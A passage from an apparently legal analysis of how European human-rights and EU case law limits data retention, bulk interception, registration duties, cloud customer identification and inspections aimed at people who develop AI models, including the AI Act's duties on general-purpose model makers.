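The bill would also introduce quick freezing. A prosecutor could order a provider to preserve metadata for up to three months, and a court could extend the order by up to three more. The order would require facts suggesting an offence, and the person affected would need some personal or spatial connection to it. The provider would receive €25 for each phone number or other identifier. The bill also allows freezing for certain lesser offences committed by telephone or online. This part may be vulnerable to legal challenge, because the Court has so far approved freezing for serious crime and national security.

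### A duty to keep records on every AI developer

A parliament worried about dangerous models might require internet and cloud providers to store, for 12 months, the connection and location data of every customer who develops AI and logs of the machines those customers rent. The purpose would be to let investigators find out who had worked on a model that caused harm.

An internet provider cannot reliably tell which of its customers develop AI. Encrypted traffic between a flat and a data centre could come from a customer training a model, backing up photographs or working for a bank. To be sure of covering every developer, the provider would have to store the data of all its customers, which is general retention. A duty to do so would be unlawful for the reasons the Court gave in 2014, and after *SpaceNet* a shorter retention period would not make it lawful.

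Cloud providers know more about their customers than communications providers do, but the ePrivacy Directive does not cover most of their work, because renting out computers is usually not a communications service. The Charter still applies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (full judgment in Statewatch's *CJEU cases 511/18, 512/18 and 520/18*, 2020), the Court also examined a French law of 2004 and a decree of 2011 that required companies hosting online content to keep records for a year of who had created, changed or deleted material. It held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, read with the Charter, rules out general retention by hosting companies too. The case did not concern renting graphics processors to train models, but logs showing when each developer worked, on which files and from which address are at least as revealing, so the same reasoning should apply.

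The state could instead give providers a list of registered developers and require them to store data only on those people. This would affect far fewer people and would respond to the Court's complaint about monitoring the whole population, but it would not meet the Court's main objection, which was the missing link between the people monitored and a threat. The list would select people by occupation, whereas the Court's own examples of targeted retention select them because of a conviction or what investigators have found out about them. Since training a model is generally not a crime, being a developer would not establish even an indirect link to serious crime.

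The closest precedent from a regulated profession is *VD and SR*, a finance case that the Court of Justice decided on the same day as *SpaceNet*. French prosecutors had charged two people with insider dealing and related offences, partly on the basis of phone metadata. The financial markets authority had obtained the data from telecoms operators, which had to store everyone's metadata for a year. EU market-abuse law expressly lets financial supervisors demand existing traffic records, and the French Court of Cassation asked whether this implied that states could require operators to retain everyone's records. The Court of Justice held that a power to demand existing records does not authorise general retention, and that fighting market abuse does not justify it.

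The case shows that strict supervision of an industry does not loosen the rules for the telephone companies that serve it. Because the French duty covered the whole population, the judges did not have to decide whether a state could require operators to store metadata for licensed traders alone. A government could try to defend an AI law by arguing that it is similarly narrow, but it would still have to show the link that targeted retention requires.

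Financial regulation offers a workable alternative to general retention. EU law requires investment firms to record their own telephone calls and electronic messages about clients' orders and certain trades, and to keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the supervisor asks. These records concern the firm's own business, and its staff and clients know about them. The requirement doesn't cover a trader's calls to her doctor from her own phone. An AI company could keep records of its training runs and of who had access to a finished model on similar terms. This would interfere with an employee's privacy much less than having her home internet provider store a year of her movements.

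The Court might also accept a narrow retention duty for telecoms providers if it was based on a specific threat. For example, intelligence might show that a foreign service is trying to steal a particular model by approaching the engineers who can copy it. A state could then order providers to retain metadata from those engineers' work accounts for six months. Evidence that the engineers are being targeted would link them to the threat, and the order would end unless the evidence still supported it. No judgment has approved such an order, but it is much closer to the Court's examples than an order covering everyone in the field.

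For most investigations, existing records would provide much of the necessary evidence. Cloud customers pay by use, so providers keep invoices for tax and accounting purposes. An invoice for 1,000 processors over 30 days, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, points to roughly 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Investigators can therefore estimate the size of a training run without records of the developer's communications. A government would have difficulty showing that retaining a year of contact and location data is strictly necessary when investigators could answer the same question with invoices and, once suspicion arises, an order to preserve data. The law gives states more room to require providers to check who their customers are.

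Stored IP addresses would help in one common situation, where someone uploads a model for designing pathogens to a public website that logs the address. Police who suspected an offence could use the German register to find the subscriber, but only within three months of the upload. The register would not show whether the subscriber had trained the model or ever rented computing power.

The Court also allows temporary general retention for national security. If a government had solid grounds to believe that a group was about to use an AI system to disable the power grid, it could order providers to store everyone's metadata, including developers', for a limited period. It could not use the data to prosecute a researcher for an unrelated crime or for breaking a licensing rule.

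## What do courts require of bulk interception?

Most international data travels through fibre-optic cables, and an intelligence service with access to a cable can copy the traffic. In bulk interception, the service collects large flows of communications and then filters them for items of interest. It obtains both the content of messages and their metadata, and it doesn't need a suspect before it starts. A survey in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* lists at least seven states that officially ran such systems, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

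The Court's Grand Chamber decided the Swedish case and *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) on 25 May 2021. It held that the Convention allows bulk interception in principle, but that both countries had violated Article 8 because their safeguards had gaps.

### The British and Swedish systems

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the British agency GCHQ was tapping cables and storing huge volumes of data. Campaign groups, journalists and others who thought their work made them likely targets brought cases against the United Kingdom at the European Court of Human Rights. The government would neither confirm nor deny the operation, but a parliamentary committee described two GCHQ systems in 2015.

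Both systems tapped bearers, the channels that make up a cable. The global internet has about 100,000 bearers. One system covered a very small percentage of them, compared the traffic with a list of strong selectors (search terms that identify a known target, such as an email address), and discarded whatever did not match. The other covered even fewer bearers. It removed the material least likely to be useful and ran complex searches on the rest. Analysts could open only the items that these searches had placed on an index.

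A minister authorised the interception by warrant. The warrant had to aim at external communications, which have a sender or recipient outside the British Islands. This definition could include the web browsing and cloud storage of people in Britain, so it could cover a London developer who kept training data on a server abroad.

Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, worked under tighter rules. It could intercept communications for only eight purposes, such as surveying military threats, weapons proliferation and serious external threats to infrastructure. Except in urgent cases, it needed a permit in advance from a special court, which heard from a lawyer or judge representing the public's interest in privacy. The permit specified the bearers and the selectors, or at least the categories of selectors, and lasted up to six months. The FRA could use a selector that related directly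 to a particular person only if doing so was exceptionally important to its work.

### Four stages of growing intrusion

The Court divided bulk interception into four stages, although real systems do not always keep them apart:

1. The service intercepts communications and their metadata and stores them for a time, discarding some immediately.
2. Computers apply selectors to the stored material.
3. Analysts examine the items that the selectors have found.
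4. The service keeps and uses the results, for example in a report or by sharing them with a foreign partner.

Article 8 applies at every stage, but the Court considered that the interference increases with each one. In its view, intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads a person's messages or studies information about that person. In data retention, by contrast, the Court of Justice treats storing everyone's metadata as a serious interference even if nobody looks at it.

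The two courts are closer on metadata itself. Several governments argued in Strasbourg that metadata deserves less protection than content. The Grand Chamber disagreed, because metadata can reveal a great deal even when the messages are encrypted. It applied the same safeguards to metadata and content, but accepted that the detailed rules may differ.

### Why the Court accepted bulk interception

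Bulk interception can reveal threats that nobody has yet identified, whereas a wiretap requires a known target. The United Kingdom's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who had access to secret material, concluded that no combination of targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products could replace bulk interception. One reason was that internet traffic takes unpredictable routes. The Court relied on his findings and called bulk interception vital for identifying threats to national security.

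States have wide discretion over whether to use bulk interception against serious external threats, but less over how they run it. Two of the *Weber* safeguards require the law to specify which offences can justify interception and which categories of people can have their communications intercepted. The Court dropped both for bulk interception, and considered reasonable suspicion less relevant, because they do not fit a search for unknown threats. A developer whose messages pass through a tapped cable therefore loses the protections that matter most against an ordinary wiretap.

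The Court requires bulk interception to have what it calls end-to-end safeguards. The authorities must assess at each stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation at the outset and must know its purpose and the bearers or routes it is likely to affect. The operation must then be subject to independent supervision and a later review.

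The approval must also identify at least the types of selectors. The Court did not require a full list, because services use very large numbers of selectors and change them often. Before a service uses a strong selector linked to an identifiable person, it must record why the selector is necessary and proportionate, and someone must check this separately. This check can take place inside the service.

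The law must settle eight matters. The table compares the Court's findings for the two countries.

| Matter | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for interception | Broad, but acceptable with other safeguards | Clear |
| Circumstances in which a person's communications may be intercepted | Clear enough | Clear enough |
| Authorisation | Defective: no independent approval, and no prior check on selectors | Sound: a court gives approval |
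| Selecting, examining and using material | Adequate except for vague certificates and weak control of selectors | Adequate |
| Passing material to others | Adequate | Defective: no duty to consider privacy before sending material abroad |
| Duration, storage and deletion | Adequate, but the government should have published some storage limits | Mostly clear, with a gap for material that contains no personal data |
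| Independent supervision | Effective | Effective |
| Later review | Effective | Defective: no reasoned decisions, and a conflict of roles |

The defects in the British system came early in the process. A minister approved the warrants, which did not have to mention categories of selectors, and analysts could add a person's email address as a selector without anyone else's prior approval. The certificates that limited what analysts could read used phrases as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". Britain had strong checks later in the process. In 2016, inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year, and anyone who suspected surveillance could go to the special tribunal that the Court had approved in *Kennedy*. The Court praised these checks but held that they could not make up for the early defects.

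The court also found a violation of journalists' freedom of expression. Before a service uses a selector it knows is connected to a journalist, a judge or similar independent body must decide that an overriding public interest justifies its use. Voorhoof (2021) notes that Britain had meanwhile replaced the rules with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under that act, a judicial commissioner must normally approve a minister's warrant.

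In Sweden, by contrast, a court checked operations in advance, but the FRA could send intelligence abroad whenever it saw a national interest, without weighing the harm to the people concerned or checking how the recipient would protect the data. People could complain to an inspectorate, but it also supervised the FRA, so it might have to judge its own work. It told complainants only that it had investigated. According to the government, the inspectorate made 141 such checks between 2009 and 2018 and found no improper collection, but nobody outside could tell how thorough the checks were. Fifteen of the 17 judges found a violation, although a smaller panel of the Court had cleared Sweden in 2018.

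### The judges who wanted stricter rules

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed that both countries had violated Article 8, but thought the new test was too weak. In their opinion in *Big Brother Watch*, they objected that the Court assesses each system as a whole, so a strong safeguard can make up for a missing one. They would have made every minimum safeguard mandatory. They also considered the initial interception a significant interference, because it gives the state the messages of perhaps millions of people and may change how people behave.

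Their main objection concerned strong selectors, such as a particular person's address. They argued that searching for one is largely comparable to a wiretap. They wanted a judge to approve such a search, on evidence that the person may be acting against a specific national security interest or be in contact with someone who is. They doubted that a colleague inside the service could assess a request impartially.

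This objection is hard to answer. The service could ask a judge before searching for one researcher's email address, even if selectors in general are too numerous for outside approval, as the majority could reply. Sweden's court already applied a stricter standard to selectors that identify a person, although the Grand Chamber never learned how it did so in practice. The majority could also reply that the service sees only the part of a person's traffic that crosses the chosen bearers.

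Judge Pinto de Albuquerque criticised this lack of information in an opinion attached to *Centrum för rättvisa*. He also considered several of Sweden's purposes for interception too vague. He asked whether the purpose on weapons and related products, which also covers goods with both civil and military uses, might permit economic espionage for Swedish manufacturers. The same question would arise if a state added AI models to such a list.

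The majority also accepted, by 12 votes to 5, Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign services (Court press release, *UK surveillance regime*, 2021). Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021) dissented on this point as well. This ruling matters for AI research because many developers use American cloud and email services, so a European agency may find it easier to ask a US partner for developers' messages than to intercept them itself.

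Many outside critics sided with the minority. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with those who saw the two judgments as normalising mass surveillance. That description is fair as to the principle, because since 2021 applicants in Strasbourg can successfully challenge only how a state carries out bulk interception, not the practice itself.

### Luxembourg also limits what a state may collect

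The Court of Justice of the EU first considers whether the state may collect the data at all, and then considers the safeguards. Its retention rulings allow a state to require the retention of everyone's metadata only for a limited time and during a serious threat to national security. The Court is stricter about content. In *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), a case about transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States, it said that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Under the Charter, no aim can justify such an interference.

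The Court of Justice also set rules for filtering in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned a French law that made providers run automated searches on all their users' metadata to detect possible terrorist threats. The court allowed this only during the kind of threat that justifies temporary general retention, and with the same outside review. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must check each match before the authorities act against anyone. The Strasbourg Court does not require a comparable threat before a service applies its selectors.

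In the Swedish case, Norway urged the European Court of Human Rights not to borrow from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. It argued that 19 Convention states were then outside the EU and that the EU Charter, unlike the Convention, contains a separate right to data protection. It also objected to the Court of Justice's test of strict necessity. The Grand Chamber developed its own test, so EU members must satisfy two sets of rules.

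As with data retention, the EU rules apply when an EU member makes a telecoms company search its traffic or hand it over, but mostly not when an intelligence service uses only its own equipment. A state that relies on a company must face a serious threat, set a time limit, and avoid demanding everybody's data or gaining generalised access to content. It must also meet all of Strasbourg's requirements, from independent approval to a later review. A government that is unsure whether EU law applies would be wise to follow the stricter rule on each point. Britain and Switzerland are bound only by the Convention.

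### Germany's constitutional limits

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on bulk interception in May 2020, a year before the Strasbourg judgments. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had challenged the law under which the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, monitored foreigners abroad. The government argued that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, did not protect foreigners outside the country. The court held that the secrecy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press bind German authorities wherever they act, and found the law unconstitutional.

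Like the European Court of Human Rights, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service may search traffic without suspecting anyone in particular. But it said that the Basic Law does not permit global and sweeping surveillance, even for foreign intelligence, and that parliament must limit the volume of data and the area covered. It also required protection for confidential relationships, such as those of journalists and lawyers, and independent oversight with court-like powers.

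Parliament passed new rules in 2021, effective January 2022, that limit collection to 30% of the transmission capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks. A limit that high can hardly restrict any intelligence service, which suggests that a cap on volume protects people only if it is tied to what the service needs.

A second case concerned the BND's power to search communications between Germany and other countries for signs of serious international cyberattacks. The German civil liberties group GFF and Amnesty International filed a complaint against the surveillance law in 2016, according to GFF's *Article 10 Act*. In its *Order of 8 October 2024*, the Federal Constitutional Court said that the interference was significantly more severe than the one it had examined in 1999, because people now use electronic communication so much more. But it accepted the power in principle because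 of the overriding public interest in detecting such threats, heise online reports.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the details of the power. The law did too little to remove purely domestic communications and gave foreigners abroad too little protection for the most intimate parts of private life. It also let the BND delete its records too early for a proper review, and the commission overseeing the searches did not provide control equivalent to a court's. The court allowed the old provision to continue, under certain conditions, until 31 December 2026 at the latest. As of early December, that deadline is a few weeks away, and the BND will lose the power unless replacement rules are in force by then.

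The cyberattack power would not cover a general search for people who train AI models. The law refers to attacks, and training a model is not an attack, even if the model can break into computers. The BND would need signs that someone was preparing to use the model in an attack.

### Researchers outside the country

AI research teams often work across several countries, so an intelligence service may intercept the communications of people who have never visited its country. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), an IT professional in Florida and a security researcher in Berlin suspected that British agencies had intercepted their communications. The British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because they lived abroad, and the government argued that they were outside the United Kingdom's jurisdiction under the Convention.

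The European Court of Human Rights held that a state interferes with a person's communications in the place where it intercepts, searches and uses them. It compared this to searching someone's house while the owner is abroad. GCHQ would have done this work in Britain, so the Convention applied, and the Court found a violation for the reasons it had given in *Big Brother Watch*. A developer in Toronto whose email passes through a cable in Cornwall can therefore rely on Article 8 against the United Kingdom.

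The judgment does not settle what happens if the service taps a cable abroad and analyses the data there. German law is clearer, because the 2020 ruling binds the BND wherever it collects or searches the data.

### Passing intercepted material to a regulator

An intelligence service might come across evidence that a company has broken AI rules and want to tell the regulator. The nearest precedent is *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on 1 April 2025. Dutch investigators had lawfully tapped telephones in criminal cases. Prosecutors passed some of the material to the Competition Authority, which used it in price-fixing proceedings.

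The Court treated the transfer as a separate interference, so a lawful wiretap does not by itself make it lawful to share the recordings. An authority may pass on only material that it collected in line with the Convention. The law must make clear when the authority may share material and how the recipient must handle it, and independent review must be available. The state's discretion depends partly on the nature and content of the data.

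The Court ruled in favour of the Netherlands. According to its notice *Judgment concerning the Netherlands* (2025), the transfers were lawful, the procedural safeguards were sufficient, and the companies could contest the transfers effectively. Ward (2025) points out that most of the many dissenting opinions concern the safeguards, so the judges disagreed considerably about how much protection such a transfer needs.

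A regulator could not rely on this judgment alone to obtain bulk intercepts. The Dutch material came from wiretaps in criminal investigations, whereas a bulk system collects messages from people nobody suspects. Sweden does not allow its signals intelligence to be used in criminal investigations, and the British rules generally kept intercepted material out of legal proceedings. The Strasbourg Court took both restrictions into account when assessing the grounds for interception. If a state removed such a restriction so that its regulator could fine AI companies, it would need stronger safeguards elsewhere.

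EU and German law are stricter about this kind of reuse. In a 2023 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that authorities investigating an official's corruption-related misconduct may not use metadata that providers had kept to help fight serious crime. Germany's 2020 judgment allows the BND to pass on personal data from strategic surveillance only to protect especially important interests, and only if there are specific indications of a danger or a serious offence. A company's failure to file documents about a model would meet neither condition. The BND could more easily justify a warning that someone was about to use the model to attack a hospital network.

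### A search for AI training terms

Suppose an EU country's intelligence service believes a foreign group is training a model to attack power grids. It wants to search cross-border traffic for "gradient clipping" and "learning rate schedule", two ordinary phrases from neural network training, and for the email address of a professor in Toronto who wrote software the group uses.

The service chooses bearers that connect a cluster of data centres with other countries. The Convention allows interception to protect infrastructure from a serious foreign threat, but interception to follow the progress of AI research in general would be much harder to justify. An independent body must know the purpose and the likely bearers before it approves the operation. EU law would very probably prohibit the service from ordering a cable company to copy all the traffic for it.

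**Selection.** The approval has to mention the category "technical terms used in AI training", but not each phrase. Suppose the bearers carry 200 million readable messages a day and one in 10,000 contains a chosen phrase, producing 20,000 matches. If 20 of these come from the group, 99.9% come from students, engineers and others unconnected to it. The service could narrow the search by requiring each message also to name a particular grid control system. It would still miss anything it could not decrypt, which might include most of the group's messages.

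The professor's address would produce far fewer matches, but all of them would concern one person and might include messages to her doctor or her children. The Convention therefore requires a written justification and a separate check before anyone uses the address. The fact that a dangerous group has downloaded her software would be a poor justification, since thousands of harmless people may have downloaded it too. Evidence that she is advising the group would be much better. Under Swedish law the search would also have to be of exceptional importance, and the three judges in *Big Brother Watch* would have required a judge's approval. If she lived in the country doing the surveillance, the service would also have to explain why it did not apply for an ordinary wiretap, which has stricter conditions.

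**Examination.** A team that can open 500 messages a day would read 2.5% of the 20,000 keyword matches. If it picked them at random, it would find a message from the group about once every two days. That would make it hard to show that reading the other messages was necessary. Analysts need a recorded reason for opening an item, and the service must delete material it no longer needs. If the professor's messages turn out to be about teaching and family matters, the service should stop using her address.

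**Use.** The service may report a planned attack to its government. It may also warn a foreign partner if the law regulates such transfers, the partner can keep the data secure and restrict further disclosure, and the transfer is subject to independent control. If a keyword match instead shows that a start-up has missed a deadline for reporting its model, the service should not pass the message to the AI regulator unless a clear law allows this and the start-up can contest it.

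## May developers and cloud providers be made to register, report and identify customers?

The simplest way for a state to find out who is building large AI models is to require developers to tell it. Duties to register, report incidents, admit inspectors and check customers' identities all interfere with protected rights, so they need a clear basis in law and must be proportionate to their aim. But courts accept them on much weaker grounds than they would require for a wiretap, and the EU already imposes several of them on companies that make AI models.

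### Why courts are more lenient with open duties

Courts are more lenient about open duties to disclose information than about secret surveillance because a company that receives a written demand for documents knows who is asking, why, and what it would hand over. It can take advice, refuse and let a court decide. Open duties also tend to cover a defined set of facts about a business, whereas a wiretap picks up whatever people say.

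In *Michaud v France* (2012), a Paris lawyer challenged rules requiring lawyers to report suspicions that a client was laundering money. He argued that nobody could tell what counted as a suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights thought this was a matter of common sense for a group as well informed as lawyers, and found no violation of Article 8. It gave weight to the fact that the duty did not cover the defence of clients in court, and that reports went first to the head of the bar, who checked them before passing them on.

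The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Belgian Association of Tax Lawyers* (2024). EU law requires tax advisers and others to report certain cross-border tax arrangements, even legal ones. The Court upheld the duty against complaints that its terms were vague and that it intruded on private life. A duty to report a lawful training run would therefore not be unusual, as long as developers can tell when it applies.

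### The AI Act's duties on model makers

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter binds anyone who places such a model on the EU market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this includes companies based outside the EU.

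The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. The Commission can also decide that a smaller model poses systemic risk because of its abilities, and a company can try to show that a model above the threshold does not.

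| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Makers of models that reach the systemic-risk threshold | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 53 | Makers of all general-purpose models, with exceptions for open-source models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| 54 | Makers based outside the EU, with a similar exception | Appoint a representative in the EU |
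| 55 | Makers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft |

The two-week notification period starts when the model meets the threshold or when the company learns that it will. Large training runs take so much planning that the company usually knows beforehand. The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk.

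The technical documentation includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data, and the computation and energy used to train it. The company keeps this documentation and hands it over on request, but it must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model.

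Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand and set a deadline. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's decision must specify the means of access, which must suit the aim of the evaluation. Within that limit, the Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), the servers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

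In urgent cases, the European Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must find that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, can object to an outside expert who lacks independence, and can see the documents behind the accusation, with other firms' secrets removed.

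The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Eight days earlier, the Commission had gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU courts have not had time to rule on the regulation or the fining power. A company would probably base a challenge on the Charter's protection of property and of the freedom to run a business, since its model's weights may be its most valuable asset. The Commission could answer that its access is confidential, tied to a stated aim and subject to court review. The Commission's right to the same access as employees seems the most vulnerable to challenge. In some companies, that access could extend to customers' conversations or colleagues' unpublished work, which evaluators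 would not need in order to test most of a model's abilities.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into use, except for testing in real-world conditions. Both exemptions depend on the model's purpose or stage of development, so it doesn't matter who counts as a researcher, which is a difficult question under academic freedom. A company laboratory can rely on the pre-market exemption as easily as a university can. The Act also excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them.

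The pre-market exemption is hard to reconcile with a notification duty that can begin during training. On the most natural reading, the duty covers models intended for the EU market but not a large model that nobody intends to release. A recital in the Act's preamble states that purely internal use will usually not count as placing a model on the market, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals cannot create duties on their own. A company that kept a powerful model for its own staff would therefore have an argument against giving notice of it, though relying on that argument would carry some risk.

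A national parliament could try to close this gap with its own register. Requiring commercial developers to register could conflict with the AI Act, which is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions. The Act does not cover pure research, so states probably have more freedom to regulate it, within the limits of their constitutions and the Convention.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but left the duties, thresholds and exclusions described here unchanged. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, new powers to inspect companies.

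### A public register of AI projects

The closest precedent for a register of AI projects is Germany's register of genetically modified organisms. Since 2005, it has listed all sites where farmers grow modified crops or scientists release modified organisms in field trials. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged the register, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010).

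Scientists must report a field trial at least three working days before it begins, and farmers must report a crop at least three months before sowing. Anyone can look up online which organism is growing on which plot, how it has been modified and how large the area is. The farmer's name and address are in a closed part of the register. The authority discloses them only to someone who shows a justified interest, and only if it has no reason to think that the farmer's interest in secrecy outweighs that interest. The authority deletes entries after 15 years.

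Saxony-Anhalt argued that the register would help activists who destroy crops, and that publishing the name of the municipality would be enough. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the interference was serious. Local people can easily work out who farms a plot, anyone can copy the online data and use it to plan a crime, and farmers who do not report face fines.

Several points supported the reporting duty. The farmers had given cause for observation by doing something that could considerably affect the environment and other people. Reporting took little effort and concerned only their work. The court thought the duty did not heavily burden scientists' freedom of research. The state also did not have to prove that modified crops were harmful. The court held that parliament had a particular duty of care because science had not settled the crops' long-term effects.

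A government defending an AI register could rely on that last point, since experts disagree at least as much about the long-term effects of large models. In other ways the comparison is weaker. Crops grow outdoors in view, which is one reason the court did not regard their location as a trade secret. A training run takes place inside a guarded building, and its size and timing may be valuable to a competitor. Neighbouring farmers also need to know where modified crops are grown so they can keep the pollen out of their own harvest. Knowing which model a data centre is training would not help its neighbours protect themselves, but a thief or saboteur could use the address.

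The precedent fits the publication of a model's weights better than training. Once the weights are public, other people can copy and spread them, and the developer cannot recall them. Modified plants that spread into the wild are similarly hard to recall.

The EU's Court of Justice is stricter about what a register may show to the public. EU rules against money laundering require companies to register their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and a 2018 directive opened this information to everyone. *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) arose after the owner of a property company and a firm called Sovim asked the Luxembourg register to hide their ownership data from the public, and it refused. The Court declared the directive's provision on public access invalid because, according to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the interference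 with owners' rights was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to its aim.

The judges accepted that public access to the data could help fight money laundering. But as eucrim explains, they compared it with the earlier rule, which required people to show a legitimate interest before seeing the data. The Commission had said that a legitimate interest was hard to define, but the Court did not consider this a good enough reason to give everyone access. According to the ruling, as reported in PwC's *EU money laundering directive*, publication also makes abuse harder to contain because anyone can keep the data and pass them on.

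The duty to register owners remained, and the authorities kept their access. According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss, professionals in Luxembourg with duties under the anti-money-laundering law soon regained access, and the national press council was to manage access for journalists.

The German and EU courts disagree about whether transparency can justify publishing information about private parties. The Federal Constitutional Court held that informing the public about genetically modified crops is a legitimate aim because it helps people form opinions on a disputed technology. The Court of Justice held that the EU's principle of transparency concerns public institutions and does not justify publishing the identity of private owners. The courts differed partly because the published data differed. Germany published the plots and organisms but kept names in the closed part of its register,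 whereas the ownership registers gave everyone access to the owners' names, nationalities, countries of residence, and months and years of birth.

An AI register could be split into public and closed parts, following the German division. The public part might name the company and the model, give the rough amount of computation and summarise the safety tests. The closed part would hold the names of engineers, the addresses of server halls and the security arrangements, and officials could consult it only for a stated reason. A public list of individuals who train models at home would very probably fail a human-rights challenge, because it would expose them to harassment and to approaches from foreign intelligence services without making anyone safer.

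### Identifying the customers of cloud providers

A developer can train a large model on rented chips, so a register of developers is of limited use unless somebody checks who is renting the chips. Governments could require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks already do. The most useful precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), on the sale of prepaid SIM cards.

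Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two German campaigners against data retention, objected to a 2004 law that made telephone companies record the identity of everyone who used a prepaid card. The companies did not need this information for billing. They had to store each phone number, the customer's name, address and date of birth, and the date of the contract, until the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended.

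By six votes to one, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8. It considered the interference "of a rather limited nature" because the data showed who held a phone number but nothing about that person's calls, contacts or movements. When the applicants pointed out that criminals could give false names or use foreign cards, the Court replied that a rule can be useful even if some people evade it. Only 15 of the 34 European countries it surveyed had a similar duty, and this lack of consensus gave Germany more discretion. The Court also declined to apply the standards of review from its surveillance cases because those cases concerned more serious intrusions.

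Judge Ranzoni dissented, arguing that identifying the person behind a number lets the authorities link that person to everything else they know about the number. In 2015 the authorities consulted about 35 million sets of customer data through an automated system. They did not have to give reasons or tell the customers, and he thought it unrealistic to expect data protection officials to check so many searches. In a comment on the case, Vermeulen (2020) accuses the majority of citing EU case law selectively but defends the outcome.

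The dissent has the better argument on access to the data, and German law has since moved closer to its position. In May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules on requests for customer data because they did not consistently require a specific danger or an initial suspicion of an offence. A state may therefore make companies identify their customers, but it also needs rules on when officials may ask for the names.

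A duty on cloud providers to verify a customer's name, address and means of payment would probably be lawful on the same reasoning. Cloud providers would learn less from it than phone companies did from the SIM-card rule, because cloud customers already have accounts and usually pay by card or invoice. The duty could also exempt small customers, for example by applying only to those who use at least 10,000 chip-hours in three months. A chip-hour is one processor running for one hour. The duty would also have to cover resellers of computing time, because customers could otherwise avoid identification by buying through them.

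The legal position changes if providers also have to record what their customers do. A duty to store every customer's usage logs for a year would conflict with the case law on general data retention. Requiring providers to examine the code and data that customers upload would be more intrusive, because it would amount to reading the customers' work. For most purposes, the state needs neither measure, since providers' invoices already show who the largest users are.

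Banks must also report suspicious customers without telling them. If a government applied this rule to cloud providers, customers would not know they had been reported, and courts would look for safeguards like the filter in *Michaud*. A government could avoid much of this problem by requiring a report on every rental above a certain size and making providers say so in the contract. Customers would then know about the report and could challenge it.

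### When inspectors visit

Companies can leave things out of their reports, so regulators usually want a right to inspect. In *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), officials had searched a lawyer's office, including client files, for clues to the author of an insulting letter to a judge. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 can protect an office, because people form many of their relationships at work and often cannot separate their professional lives from their private ones. It found a violation because the warrant was too broad and no independent observer was present to protect the clients' secrets. But it added that states may have wider powers over business premises than over homes.

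*Société Colas Est v France* (2002) extended this protection to companies. In 1985, French inspectors raided 56 firms at the same time, looking for evidence of illegal agreements in road building, and took several thousand documents. French law did not then require a warrant, so officials alone decided the number, length and scope of inspections. The Court found that this left too much room for abuse.

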